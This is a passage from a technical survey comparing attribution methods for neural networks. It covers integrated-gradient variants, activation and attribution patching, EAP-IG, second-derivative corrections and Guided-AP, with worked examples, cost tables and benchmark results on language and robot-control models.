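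However, IDGI ignores how far each feature moves. In the investment model from the first section, it gives about $1,254 to the first investment and $113,746 to the second, while occlusion and IG give $105,000 and $10,000. The model is linear, so the investments don't interact and the choice of path can't explain the difference. IDGI may be useful for ranking pixels, which all share one scale, but it doesn't measure contributions more accurately than IG.

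### Paths through distributions and causal graphs

Two methods from 2026 explicitly answer a different question. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) replaces each point on the path with a cloud of random inputs. For images, the cloud starts as broad noise that is independent of the photo and ends as a narrow cloud around it. The contributions add up to the change in the *average* output over the cloud. With the paper's image settings, where the standard deviation is 1 at the start and 0.25 at the end, the sum for the example function would be about 3.32 instead of 3.

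Averaging makes the method less sensitive to isolated irregularities in the function between baseline and input. In a test with two features, Murphy and Shrestha moved a small bump in the output around a circle. The contributions from IG changed sharply when the bump crossed the straight line from baseline to input, even though the bump was far from the input. The contributions from their method changed less. On 1,000 ImageNet photos, their method came first or second on every measure and led most clearly on the measures that use the sign of the contributions. With 50 steps and 10 random samples per step, it needed 500 gradients per photo.

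*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives credit to a feature's causes as well as to the feature itself. The analyst supplies a graph of which features cause which, and a second model learns to predict each feature from its causes. Suppose the output is x2, and x1 accounts for 70% of the rise in x2 from 0 to 1. IG gives x1 a score of 0 and x2 a score of 1, while causal IG gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The nonzero score for x1 violates the dummy axiom because the model doesn't use x1.

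That is intentional, since Michiels and colleagues want to find the genes that drive a biological response, not only those a model uses directly. In data on immune cells exposed to interferon-β, a signalling protein, Causal IG scored two to three times as high as IG at ranking responsive regulator genes above other genes. IG was better at finding the genes whose activity differed most between exposed and unexposed cells. Causal IG's results got worse when the researchers removed or reversed links in the graph, but adding false links did little harm. They advise against using Causal IG to debug a model.

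## Estimating the effect of components inside a language model

The features so far have been inputs, such as pixels, words or measurements. The same estimators also work on the intermediate values a network computes. To find out which parts of a language model produce a certain behaviour, researchers treat each part's output as a feature and the computation that follows as the function.

### Components as features

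Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, and repeatedly adds to it. Attention heads add information from other tokens, and MLP blocks add the output of a small network that processes each token separately. The analyst can score whole heads and blocks, single neurons inside an MLP block, or edges. An edge is the part of one component's input that comes from a particular earlier component.

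A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large fixed set. Its features are the strengths of these directions, and they are often easier to interpret than neurons. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), people rated the interpretability of randomly chosen features and neurons from 0 to 100. Features averaged 52.8 and neurons 32.6.

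The baseline usually comes from a second prompt. For example, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) pairs "The keys on the cabinet" with "The key on the cabinet". The output to explain is the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs. Researchers call the first prompt clean and the second corrupted. The clean run serves as the input x, and the corrupted run serves as the baseline x'.

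For sparse-autoencoder features, some researchers use zero as the baseline instead. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, argue that zero is reasonable for these features, but not for neurons, because a feature is nonzero only when it moves part of the activation away from its mean. But with a zero baseline, a feature that is inactive on the clean prompt always scores zero, even if it would be active on the corrupted one.

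The scores of components in different layers don't add up to the total difference. If component A affects the output only through component B, replacing either one produces the same change, and the sum counts it twice. Completeness can only hold for a set of activations that every route to the output passes through exactly once, such as the residual stream of all tokens after one layer.

### Order of runs and cost

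Activation patching measures the single-feature difference:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and store its activations.
2. Run the clean prompt and record the output.
3. For each component i, run the clean prompt again with the component's activation a_i replaced by the stored value a'_i. Later components respond to the change as usual.

effect of component i = F(clean run) − F(clean run with a'_i in place of a_i)

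Many papers subtract in the other order, which reverses the sign. For N components, the procedure takes N + 2 forward passes per pair of prompts.

Attribution patching is gradient times difference:

estimate for component i = (a_i − a'_i) · ∂F/∂a_i

The gradient comes from the clean run. If the activation is a vector, the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The method takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass, regardless of the number of components.

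In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) apply this to edges and call it edge attribution patching (EAP). One backward pass is enough for all edges. A component's input is the sum of the outputs of earlier components, so the gradient with respect to that input is the same for every edge that ends there.

The saving depends on how finely the analyst divides the model. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 edges according to Hanna and colleagues, so exact patching takes 32,493 forward passes for a single pair of prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines models with 234 to 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but 229,376 to 350,208 MLP neurons. At the upper ends of these ranges, exact patching on 1,000 pairs of prompts would take about 1.2 million forward passes for heads and blocks and 350 million for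 neurons. The first is feasible on small models, but the second is rarely worth attempting.

Sparse autoencoders increase the number of components further. Those that Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model, have over 600,000 features per token position. Only about 1,900 are active at a typical position, and with a zero baseline the analyst can skip the rest because they are already at zero.

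Some researchers patch in the opposite direction, inserting clean activations into the corrupted run and taking the gradient there, as in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026). This measures the effect of restoring a component instead of the effect of losing it. As the first section explained, the two can differ greatly when components are substitutes or complements. An attribution score and a patching score are therefore comparable only if both are computed in the same direction.

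### Which activations move along the path

Integrated gradients (IG) needs a path from the corrupted activations to the clean ones, and there are several choices of which activations to vary along it. If only the scored component's activation is varied and later components are recomputed, as in activation patching, the proof of completeness applies to a function of that one activation. The exact integral then equals the component's patching effect.

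Applying integrated gradients (IG) to each component separately doesn't save computation, because computing gradients at several points takes more computation than the single run that measures the component's effect directly. IG saves computation only if many components share the same runs, which means changing them together.

To see the difference this makes in the example function, suppose x1, x2 and x3 are the activations of three components in the same layer, with values (1, 1, 1) in the clean run and (0, 0, 0) in the corrupted run.

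| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Attribution patching | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Exact IG, only the scored component moves | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Exact IG, all three move together | ½ | 7/6 | 4/3 |

When all three move together, adding steps does not bring the result closer to the patching effects, because IG then divides the joint effects among the three.

Published methods let several components share the same runs of the model. In the formula that Marks and colleagues give for sparse-autoencoder features, only the scored feature moves, through ten evenly spaced points that include the corrupted value but not the clean one. However, they state that the extra computation grows with the number of points and the depth of the network, not with the number of features, which suggests that all the features in one layer share runs and so move together. Hanna and Mueller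 follow this approach, with zero as the other end of the path.

EAP-IG, the method of Hanna and colleagues, moves the input embeddings of all tokens together, and every activation in the network follows. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

(z_u − z'_u) · (1/m) · sum of ∂F/∂(input of v) at the embeddings e' + (k/m)(e − e'), for k = 1, …, m

Here z_u and z'_u are u's clean and corrupted outputs, and e and e' are the clean and corrupted embeddings. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate important components, compares this method with a version that works layer by layer.

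| Method | What moves | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The scored component, in one jump | N + 2 | 0 |
| Attribution patching, including EAP | Nothing | 2 | 1 |
| IG, one component at a time | The scored component | About N·m | About N·m |
| IG, one layer at a time (Marks and colleagues; Hanna and Mueller) | All components in the layer | About L·m | About L·m |
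| EAP-IG (Hanna and colleagues) | All input embeddings | m + 1 | m |

L is the number of layers, or more precisely the number of groups of components that must run one after another.

EAP-IG can differ from activation patching even if there is only one component. The embeddings move in a straight line at constant speed, but an internal activation may change slowly at first and quickly later. Suppose a component computes h = e² and the output is h², with e going from 0 to 1. Patching h changes the output by 1. The gradient with respect to h is 2h = 2e², which averages 2/3 as e moves, so EAP-IG gives 2/3 even with unlimited steps. Weighting each gradient by the speed at which h is changing at that point would give 1. Moving the activations themselves in a straight line, as the layer-by-layer version does, avoids this particular error.

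### Early measurements of agreement

The first comparisons with exact patching used very small models. Syed and colleagues tested EAP on a small transformer that completes the documentation of Python functions. Across edges, the estimated effects explained about a quarter of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which they interpreted as attribution patching overstating effects by a factor of about two.

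That reading is doubtful. The slope of an ordinary regression line is the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. An R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, so a slope of 0.531 implies that the estimates and the measured effects had almost the same standard deviation. The line is shallow because the points scatter widely, and halving every estimate wouldn't reduce the scatter.

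They took the edge with the largest estimate and gradually changed its activation from the clean to the corrupted value. The output rose steeply at first and then flattened out, so extrapolating from the slope at the clean end gave a much larger increase than the small one they measured. As a made-up example, suppose the output changes by 2λ − 1.8λ² when the activation is a fraction λ of the way to its corrupted value. The slope at λ = 0 is 2, so attribution patching predicts a change of 2, but the change at λ = 1 is only 0.2.

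Syed and colleagues found the same shape in the other outliers they examined, all of which involved edges from the model's embeddings. They suggest that a weighted average of two embeddings is an unusual input for the model. The blended photos in the section on baselines pose a similar problem.

Marks and colleagues compared estimates with exact effects for sparse-autoencoder features and error terms in Pythia-70M, using 30 prompts. Attribution patching was generally accurate, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP block and in the residual stream of the early layers. IG estimates were considerably closer to the exact effects there. They show the agreement in scatter plots without a summary statistic, so their result can't be compared directly with an R² of 0.27.

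On GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with those from activation patching on each of six tasks, and that EAP's correlation was lower on all six. But EAP-IG's total error was not consistently smaller than EAP's, which is possible because correlation doesn't depend on the overall scale of the scores. EAP was slightly better at ranking all the edges, most of which barely matter, while EAP-IG was better at identifying the top 50 or so.

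Those few edges can decide whether an analysis works. A circuit is a subset of the model that is supposed to produce a behaviour without the rest. In the task with the keys and the cabinet, the circuits that Hanna and colleagues built from EAP scores did not reproduce the model's behaviour until they contained about 1,000 edges. Unlike the other methods, EAP had not given a high score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block. Marks and colleagues also found that it underestimated this block's effects.

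### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Wulff and Cangelosi provide the clearest recent evidence that the accuracy of attribution patching depends on the model. They studied GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, two robot-control models that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. They altered the instruction by substituting synonyms, using more general words, reversing directions, naming absent objects, or deleting the text. Then they compared attribution patching with activation patching in selected layers of the part of each model that generates the movements.

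| Model | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |

A single backward pass would have been enough to rank GR00T's layers, but for π0.5 the estimates were almost unrelated to the measured effects. The p-value of 0.49 implies only about 60 comparisons, so the true correlation could be as high as roughly 0.3, which would still be too low to rely on.

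The worst errors for π0.5 occurred when the instruction gave the wrong direction, such as "right" instead of "left". In four layers, attribution patching estimated effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the measured effects were strongly negative. These cases explain only part of the failure, since leaving out all the cases with reversed directions raised the rank correlation to 0.251 but the Pearson correlation only to 0.097.

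Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that errors accumulate in the early layers, where a change passes through more nonlinear steps before it reaches the output. This would fit the earlier results on Pythia and GPT-2. But they didn't test this explanation, and the two robot models differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to any one part of their design.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports an even worse result on language models ranging from a two-layer transformer to Pythia-70M. Once training had converged, attribution patching estimates were negatively correlated with measured patching effects. The paper notes that the method is most reliable when the gradient is reasonably large, and applies integrated gradients to components instead.

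*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports that many components' errors have the same sign on a single prompt, and that components tend to be misestimated in similar ways across prompts of one task. The next section explains how to use these patterns to correct the estimates.

MIB measures what share of the model's logit difference the highest-scoring edges recover, rather than how well the scores agree with patching. It keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to 100% of edges, and sets all the others to their corrupted values. MIB's score is the average distance of the recovered share from 1 across these sizes, so 0 is best. The table shows the three tests for which Mueller and colleagues could also run exact patching. In the first two, the model must complete a sentence with the right name.

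| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact activation patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| IG, one layer at a time | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

On Qwen-2.5, the approximations did much better than the exact effects they approximate. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it was slow, which may explain part of the gap. They also point out that the effect of removing one edge may not predict that of removing many, as the section on occlusion showed for redundant features. The benchmark corrupts a large set of edges together, so a method that moves everything together may suit it better. But another method that considers many edges at once didn't come first either, so this isn't a full explanation.

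Averaging gradients didn't always help. On multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1 8B, EAP scored 0.09, EAP-IG 0.14 and the layer-by-layer version 0.13, where lower is better. On a set of harder science questions, the scores were 0.18, 0.22 and 0.37. EAP-IG still had the best average over all the tests, but an analyst can't assume it will beat a single gradient on a new model.

Li and Subramani found that the choice of estimator can matter more than the choice of task. They compared EAP-IG with RelP, which changes the rules of the backward pass (see the next section). On the same example, the two methods' scores for heads and MLP blocks had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Circuits from the two methods for the same task shared 23% of their combined components, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. This shows that at least one of the methods estimates patching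 effects poorly in these models, but it doesn't show which one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that RelP works well on the MIB tests for Llama 3.1, where it replaced the gradient in EAP and EAP-IG.

### Causes of failure in transformers

These comparisons don't isolate the causes of the errors, but small examples show how the usual parts of a transformer can produce them.

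Attention heads use softmax to convert scores for earlier tokens into weights that add up to 1. When one token has nearly all the weight, the softmax is saturated, and small changes to the scores have almost no effect. Suppose a head divides its weight between two tokens and passes on 1 from the first and 0 from the second. If the first token's score is higher by 8, its weight is 0.9997, and the slope of that weight with respect to the score is about 0.0003. In the corrupted run, the second token's score is higher by 8. Patching in the corrupted scores lowers the head's output by 0.999, but attribution patching predicts a drop of 0.005.

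Averaging the gradient over the path between the two scores largely solves this problem. Using the right endpoints of five equal steps gives an estimate of 0.95. The error affects only patches to the scores. With the attention weights fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the information it passes on, so the gradient is exact for patches to that information, at least up to the head's output.

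Normalization layers cause another kind of saturation. Before each block, a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size, so a component that makes up most of the stream can have a near-zero gradient. Suppose two components write the entries a = 10 and b = 1 to a two-entry stream, and the output is the first entry after normalization, a/√(a² + b²). The output is 0.995, and setting a to zero reduces it to 0. But the slope in a is about 0.001, so multiplying it by the change of 10 gives an estimated effect of about 0.01.

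With a zero baseline, the gradient-times-input estimates for a and b are 0.01 and −0.01. They must sum to zero because doubling the whole stream doesn't change the normalized result, which means k = 0 in the scaling rule from the section on averaging gradients. Moving the whole stream in a straight line from zero doesn't help, because the output changes only while the stream is almost zero, and a few integration steps are likely to miss that change. A corrupted prompt avoids this problem because its residual stream has a realistic size.

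The gradient can give a poor estimate of a component's total effect even when it is fairly accurate along each route to the output. Suppose a component raises the output by 5 directly but also triggers a later component that lowers it by 4.8, so its true effect is 0.2. Overestimating the direct effect by 10% gives a total of 0.7, more than three times the true value, and underestimating it by 10% gives −0.3, which has the wrong sign. Such cancellation can occur when later components compensate for a change in earlier ones, which is called self-repair. Wulff and Cangelosi mention self-repair as a possible reason for the negative scores they found in some late layers. AtP*, which the next section covers, is designed to handle both cancellation and saturated attention.

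Attribution patching can fail for every component at once, depending on the choice of output. Researchers sometimes measure the effect of a patch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the original ones. As Syed and colleagues point out, the divergence is zero for the unpatched clean run and can't be negative, so the clean run is a minimum and the gradient there is zero. Attribution patching then gives every component a score of zero. EAP-IG can still use the divergence because it takes gradients at blended inputs, where they aren't zero, but five steps may be too few. Close to the minimum, the divergence grows with the square of the distance from it. For a purely quadratic function of one activation, five right endpoints recover only 80% of the change, while five midpoints would give the exact value.

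Large changes in activation make all these problems worse because, by the Taylor formula in the section on gradients, the error grows faster than the estimate. This is a reason to use prompts that differ in a single word, and to be more cautious about patching a whole residual stream than about patching a single head.

However, the size of the change in the text does not predict the error well. In the robot instructions, substituting a synonym and reversing a direction both typically change just one word. For π0.5, the estimates had the wrong sign when the direction was reversed, but for the other kinds of change they followed the measured effects reasonably well in the early layers.

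## Correcting gradient estimates with second derivatives or a few exact runs

Attribution patching extrapolates from a single slope, so its estimate of a component's effect is wrong whenever the slope changes on the way to the corrupted activation. Researchers have tried to correct the estimates by adding second derivatives, by changing the backward pass, and by measuring a few components exactly and learning from the errors. These methods differ greatly in how much computation they need, and some estimate a different quantity from the patching effect.

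### Adding the quadratic term

The Taylor formula for a single feature carries over to a component's activation. Let δ = a' − a be the change from the clean activation to the corrupted one, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the entries of a. Then

patching effect = attribution-patching estimate − ½·δᵀHδ + remainder

where δᵀHδ is the sum of H_jk·δ_j·δ_k over all pairs of entries. The minus sign appears because a drop in the output counts as a positive effect here. Zhang and Wang compute the quadratic term and leave out only the remainder, which shrinks with the cube of the size of δ.

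An activation with 128 entries has 16,384 second derivatives, but the formula needs only one number, which software can compute without building the matrix:

1. Run a backward pass to get the gradient g, and keep the record of its computation.
2. Multiply g by δ, treating δ as a constant, to get the single number g·δ.
3. Run a second backward pass from that number. The result is the vector Hδ, known as a Hessian-vector product.
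4. Multiply Hδ by δ.

In the example function, the partial derivative for x3 is 4·x2·x3, which is 4 at the input, and δ is −1. The number in step 2 is therefore −4·x2·x3. Its derivative with respect to x3 is −4, and multiplying by δ again gives 4. The corrected estimate is 4 − ½·4 = 2, which is exact because the output is quadratic in x3.

For a quadratic, the slope halfway along the change also gives the exact effect. Here, the slope at x3 = ½ is 2. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) use midpoint gradients to compute their first-order patching effects.

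Correcting a gradient estimate with only the curvature of the activation function that a neuron feeds into takes almost no computation, but it misses most of the curvature, which comes from all the later layers that the change passes through. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting with the local value gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

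### Large changes need several steps

A quadratic correction can overshoot. Suppose a component's activation h falls from 1 to 0 and the output is h⁵, so the true effect is 1. The gradient estimate is 5. The second derivative is 20, so the correction subtracts half of that, 10. The result, −5, has the wrong sign and a larger error than the gradient estimate.

The multi-step version divides the change into K equal parts and recomputes the gradient and quadratic term at the start of each part. With five steps, the estimate for h⁵ is 0.85. In general, the error is at most L·|δ|³/(6K²), where |δ| is the length of δ and L bounds how fast the second derivatives change along the path. Going from one step to five therefore divides the error bound by 25.

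Ordinary integrated gradients (IG) with the midpoint rule converges at the same rate. Each step of the correction takes two backward passes, so five steps take as many as IG with ten points. With ten midpoints, IG gives 0.99 for h⁵. Under the same assumption, the midpoint rule's error bound is 16 times smaller for the same number of backward passes. So there is no theoretical reason to expect the second-derivative correction to be more accurate than IG.

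### Results on attention heads

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on language models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. In the name task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the corrupted prompt swaps the names. In the factual task, they replaced one token of the prompt with a random one. The output was the log-probability of the correct next token.

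They measured every head's effect by activation patching and selected the five with the largest effects. The table gives the average absolute error for these five, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Here, IG moves one head at a time.

| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps | IG, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
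| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | not run |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, facts | 41.57% | 35.79% | 32.06% | 31.95% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% | not run |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% | 63.91% |

On GPT-2 and Llama, five steps remove over 80% of the error in the name task. On Pythia-410M, one step more than doubles the error, as in the h⁵ example, and five steps bring it slightly below the uncorrected value. On the factual tasks, errors of 32–64% remain after the best correction.

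The paper also reports that one step removes 72–90% of the error for attention heads. According to its detailed results, this range applies to typical heads, whose median error was only 4–7% before that step. The table is a better guide for finding the few heads that drive a behaviour.

The correction matters more for some kinds of component than for others. For MLP neurons in Pythia-410M, it reduced the median error from 35% to 12% when the patch changed the activation function's input, but only from 4.3% to 4.0% when the patch changed its output. Patching neurons after the activation function is therefore an easy way to get good estimates.

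### Errors that more steps don't remove

The errors in the IG column are larger than the theory predicts. As the previous section explained, the exact integral equals the patching effect when only one head moves, so the error should approach zero as the number of steps grows. Zhang and Wang say this too, and treat this version of IG as the upper limit on accuracy. Yet its error is 17% on one name task and up to 64% on facts. For Pythia-410M on names, the error rose from 17.26% with 10 steps to 18.47% with 35. Zhang and Wang don't explain this in the main text or the appendices.

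The large errors in the table probably don't come from using too few steps. The five-step correction and IG approximate the same integral in different ways, yet wherever the table lists both, their errors differ by less than one percentage point. This suggests that both have converged to about the same value, which differs from the measured patching effect. This reasoning doesn't apply to a third task, completing a range of years, where the error on GPT-2 was 23% for the five-step correction and 33% for IG. Where the two agree, the integration and the patching may have changed different things, such as different token positions, or low-precision arithmetic may have distorted one of them. Both explanations are guesses, but rerunning a few heads at full precision would easily test the second.

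Until someone finds the cause of the remaining errors on factual tasks, we can't learn much from them about second derivatives. The same comparison is also useful for checking code. If IG with many steps differs from the patching effect of a single head, the two computations aren't measuring the same intervention.

### A score for doubtful estimates

Zhang and Wang also use the quadratic term to decide which estimates to distrust:

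reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2·|estimate|)

The score is the size of the correction relative to the estimate, so despite the score's name, a high value means an *unreliable* estimate. For x3 the score is 4/(2·4) = 0.5, which matches the actual error of 2 on an estimate of 4.

In the GPT-2 name task, one head that detects repeated words had a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The head's score was 1.32, well above the suggested threshold of 0.3. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, so flagging this head was justified, but the correction recovered less than half of the missing effect.

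The gap between detecting an error and correcting it is bigger for the saturated attention head from the previous section. Its output falls by 0.999, but the gradient estimate is 0.005. The score of 8 flags the error, but one corrective step gives an estimate of only 0.048. Five steps give 0.95.

The score catches most bad estimates but also flags many good ones. On 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates with errors above 50%. It flagged 40% of all estimates, and 36% of those flagged had errors that large. Out of 1,000 estimates, it would flag about 400, of which 144 would be bad, and miss 18 other bad ones.

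A low score doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate either, because the score depends on curvature at the clean activation. For example, if the output is x + 10·(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) and x falls from 2 to 0, the true effect is 12 but the gradient estimate is 2. The second derivative at x = 2 is zero, so the score is 0. Smooth activation functions avoid exact zeros in the second derivative, but they can still have almost no curvature at the clean activation and bend sharply further away.

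Computing the score takes the same Hessian-vector product as the correction. Once an analyst has the score, the one-step correction takes no extra compute, so correcting only the flagged components saves none. Zhang and Wang report 97% of the benefit for 28% of the compute on GPT-2, but this can only hold if the scores themselves take almost no compute. The score is more useful for choosing which components to patch exactly.

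### One pass for all components

Attribution patching is fast because one backward pass serves every component. The appendix to Zhang and Wang's paper describes the correction in the same way. All components change together, two backward passes produce a joint product Hδ, and the software reads off each component's part. But for component i, that part is

δ_i·(H_i1·δ_1 + … + H_in·δ_n)

which includes its interactions with all the others. The patching effect of one component requires only H_ii·δ_i², and this is also the term in the paper's own theorem about correcting selected components.

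| Estimate | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Corrected with each component's own curvature | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Corrected with the joint product | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Activation patching | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In the example function, the joint product turns a correct estimate for x2 into a wrong one and overcorrects x3.

Random signs can separate each component's own curvature from its interactions with other components. The software multiplies each component's δ by +1 or −1 at random, computes the joint product, and averages over many draws, so the interactions cancel. For x3, each draw gives either 8 or 0, and the average is the correct 4. In a large model, though, the noise from interactions is much larger than the curvature. Across the 1,152 attention heads of Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues found that the noise in one draw was 77 times the head's own curvature for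 the median head. Averaging the noise down to the size of the curvature would take about 77², or 6,000, draws per prompt, while patching all the heads exactly takes only 1,152 runs.

Computing each component's curvature separately avoids the noise but loses the speed advantage over exact patching, which needs only one forward pass per component. In one setting, Zhang and colleagues found that a single Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact measurements. For individual components, an exact run is therefore faster and more accurate than the correction.

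### Learning the errors from exact runs

The same group, including both people who developed the second-derivative method, proposed a different approach, Guided-AP, in October 2026. It uses the fact that measuring one component's effect exactly also shows how far off its gradient estimate was. If other components have similar errors, the measurement can improve their estimates too.

On a single prompt, Guided-AP works as follows:

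1. Run attribution patching on all the neurons in a layer.
2. Sort the neurons by the absolute size of their estimates and divide them into eight equal groups.
3. Patch 64 neurons exactly, drawn equally from the groups, and take the median of their errors.
4. Patch the 192 neurons with the largest remaining estimates exactly.
5. Add the median error to the estimates of all the neurons that are still unmeasured.

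The median works better than the mean because a few neurons have huge errors that would distort the shift for all the others. The sample also has to cover small estimates. When Zhang and colleagues measured only the 256 largest estimates and used the median error of those, the total error went up in eight of nine tests and nearly doubled on the name task with Gemma-2-9B.

A fair baseline for Guided-AP uses the same amount of time to replace the largest estimates with exact measurements and leaves the rest unchanged. Compared with that baseline, Guided-AP lowered the average error on Gemma-2-9B by 17% for names, 26% for facts and 20% for subject-verb agreement. On Qwen3-32B, where it measured 1% of the neurons in a layer, it lowered the error by 14–18%.

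A smaller test on Gemma-2-9B also included second derivatives and IG. The table shows the results for the name task. The error is the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute effects.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Exact patching of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| One-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
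| Five-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169.2 |
| IG on 256 neurons, eight points | 1.31% | 147.1 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact patching of all 14,336 neurons | 0% | 125.2 |

Correcting 256 neurons with five steps took longer than measuring all 14,336 exactly. Integrated gradients had the same error with four points as with eight, as expected if it had converged for the selected neurons. The anomaly in the earlier paper doesn't appear here.

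Guided-AP's advantage is small in absolute terms because attribution patching was already accurate for these neurons. Guided-AP also barely changes which neurons look important, since both it and the baseline found nearly all of the ten largest effects. The benefit also depends on the accuracy required. To bring the error below 1% on names, exact patching of the largest estimates took 7.9 times as long as Guided-AP. On subject-verb agreement, exact patching needed only 32 measurements and was faster, and on facts Guided-AP never reached 1%.

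### Corrections that carry over between prompts

The errors can also repeat from one prompt to the next. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 prompts, calculated the average error of the gradient estimates for each measured head, and used it to correct the estimate of that head's average effect on 100 new prompts. On the factual task, this cut the error of the averages by 75% for Qwen3-8B and 79% for Qwen2.5-7B, with no exact runs on the new prompts. Using the measured effects directly as averages gave errors 6 to 15 times as large as using them to correct the gradient estimates.

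But on the name task with Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure raised the error by 52%, probably because it measured heads mainly on prompts where their estimates were large, and a head's errors on those prompts may not be typical. Drawing the prompts for each head at random would avoid this bias but would require more runs on components that hardly matter.

Past errors can also guide the choice of which heads to measure on a new prompt, based on the expected size of each head's error regardless of sign. A head whose error is +3 on half the prompts and −3 on the rest has an average error of zero, but it needs checking every time. With 16 exact runs per prompt and computation projected over 10,000 prompts, learned selection beat the largest-estimates rule by 12% on the names task with Qwen3-8B. It lost by 29% on the same task with Qwen2.5-7B, and by about 20% on the facts task with both models.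 For an analysis of 100 prompts, the initial measurements never saved enough computation to make up for what they used.

### Changing the backward pass

Three other methods keep the formula of attribution patching, change in activation times gradient, but alter how the software computes one or both factors.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) developed AtP* to find components that attribution patching misses. It handles two causes of these misses. The first is saturated attention. An attention head multiplies a query vector from one token with key vectors from others to get attention scores, then applies softmax to turn them into attention weights. AtP* inserts the corrupted query or key, recomputes the softmax exactly, and multiplies the change in the attention weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. In the saturated example, the weight on the first token changes from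 0.9997 to 0.0003, which gives the correct estimate of 0.999. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

The second cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers. AtP* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute estimates. Suppose a ten-layer model has a component with a direct effect of 5 and an indirect effect of −4.8 through one later layer. If the gradient estimates the indirect effect as −5, the ordinary estimate of the total is 0. Blocking the later layer gives 5, and all the other passes give 0. The method's scaling factor divides the sum by 9, giving 0.56. This is almost three times the true effect of 0.2, but the component no longer looks irrelevant. In tests on Pythia-12B, most of the improvement came from the attention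 fix.

*RelP* (2025) aims to match activation patching more closely than attribution patching does, without using more computation. It replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for passing an output's score back through a network. The forward pass stays the same, but the backward pass treats some quantities as constants. For an activation function, the usual rule replaces the slope with the ratio of output to input. For example, if the function were 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the ratio at x = 2 would be ½, and multiplying it by the change in x from zero to 2 would give the correct effect of 1. If the corrupted activation isn't zero, the ratio generally isn't the average slope between the two activations.

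Li and Subramani also describe a rule for MLP blocks that multiply two values. The backward pass halves the gradient through the product. Halving is correct if the component feeds both values. For h·h, with h falling from 1 to 0, the gradient estimate is 2, and halving it gives the true effect of 1. If the component feeds only one of the values, the ordinary gradient is exact, so halving it gives half the true effect.

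*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) makes three changes, together called GIM:

- **Softmax:** it computes the gradient at a temperature of 2, which spreads the attention weights more evenly. In the saturated example, the estimated drop rises from 0.005 to about 0.14.
- **Normalization:** it treats the scale as a constant. For the output a/√(a² + b²) with a = 10 and b = 1, the estimate for a rises from 0.01 to the correct 0.995.
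- **Products:** it halves the gradient where attention weights multiply values, where queries multiply keys, and in MLP blocks that multiply two values.

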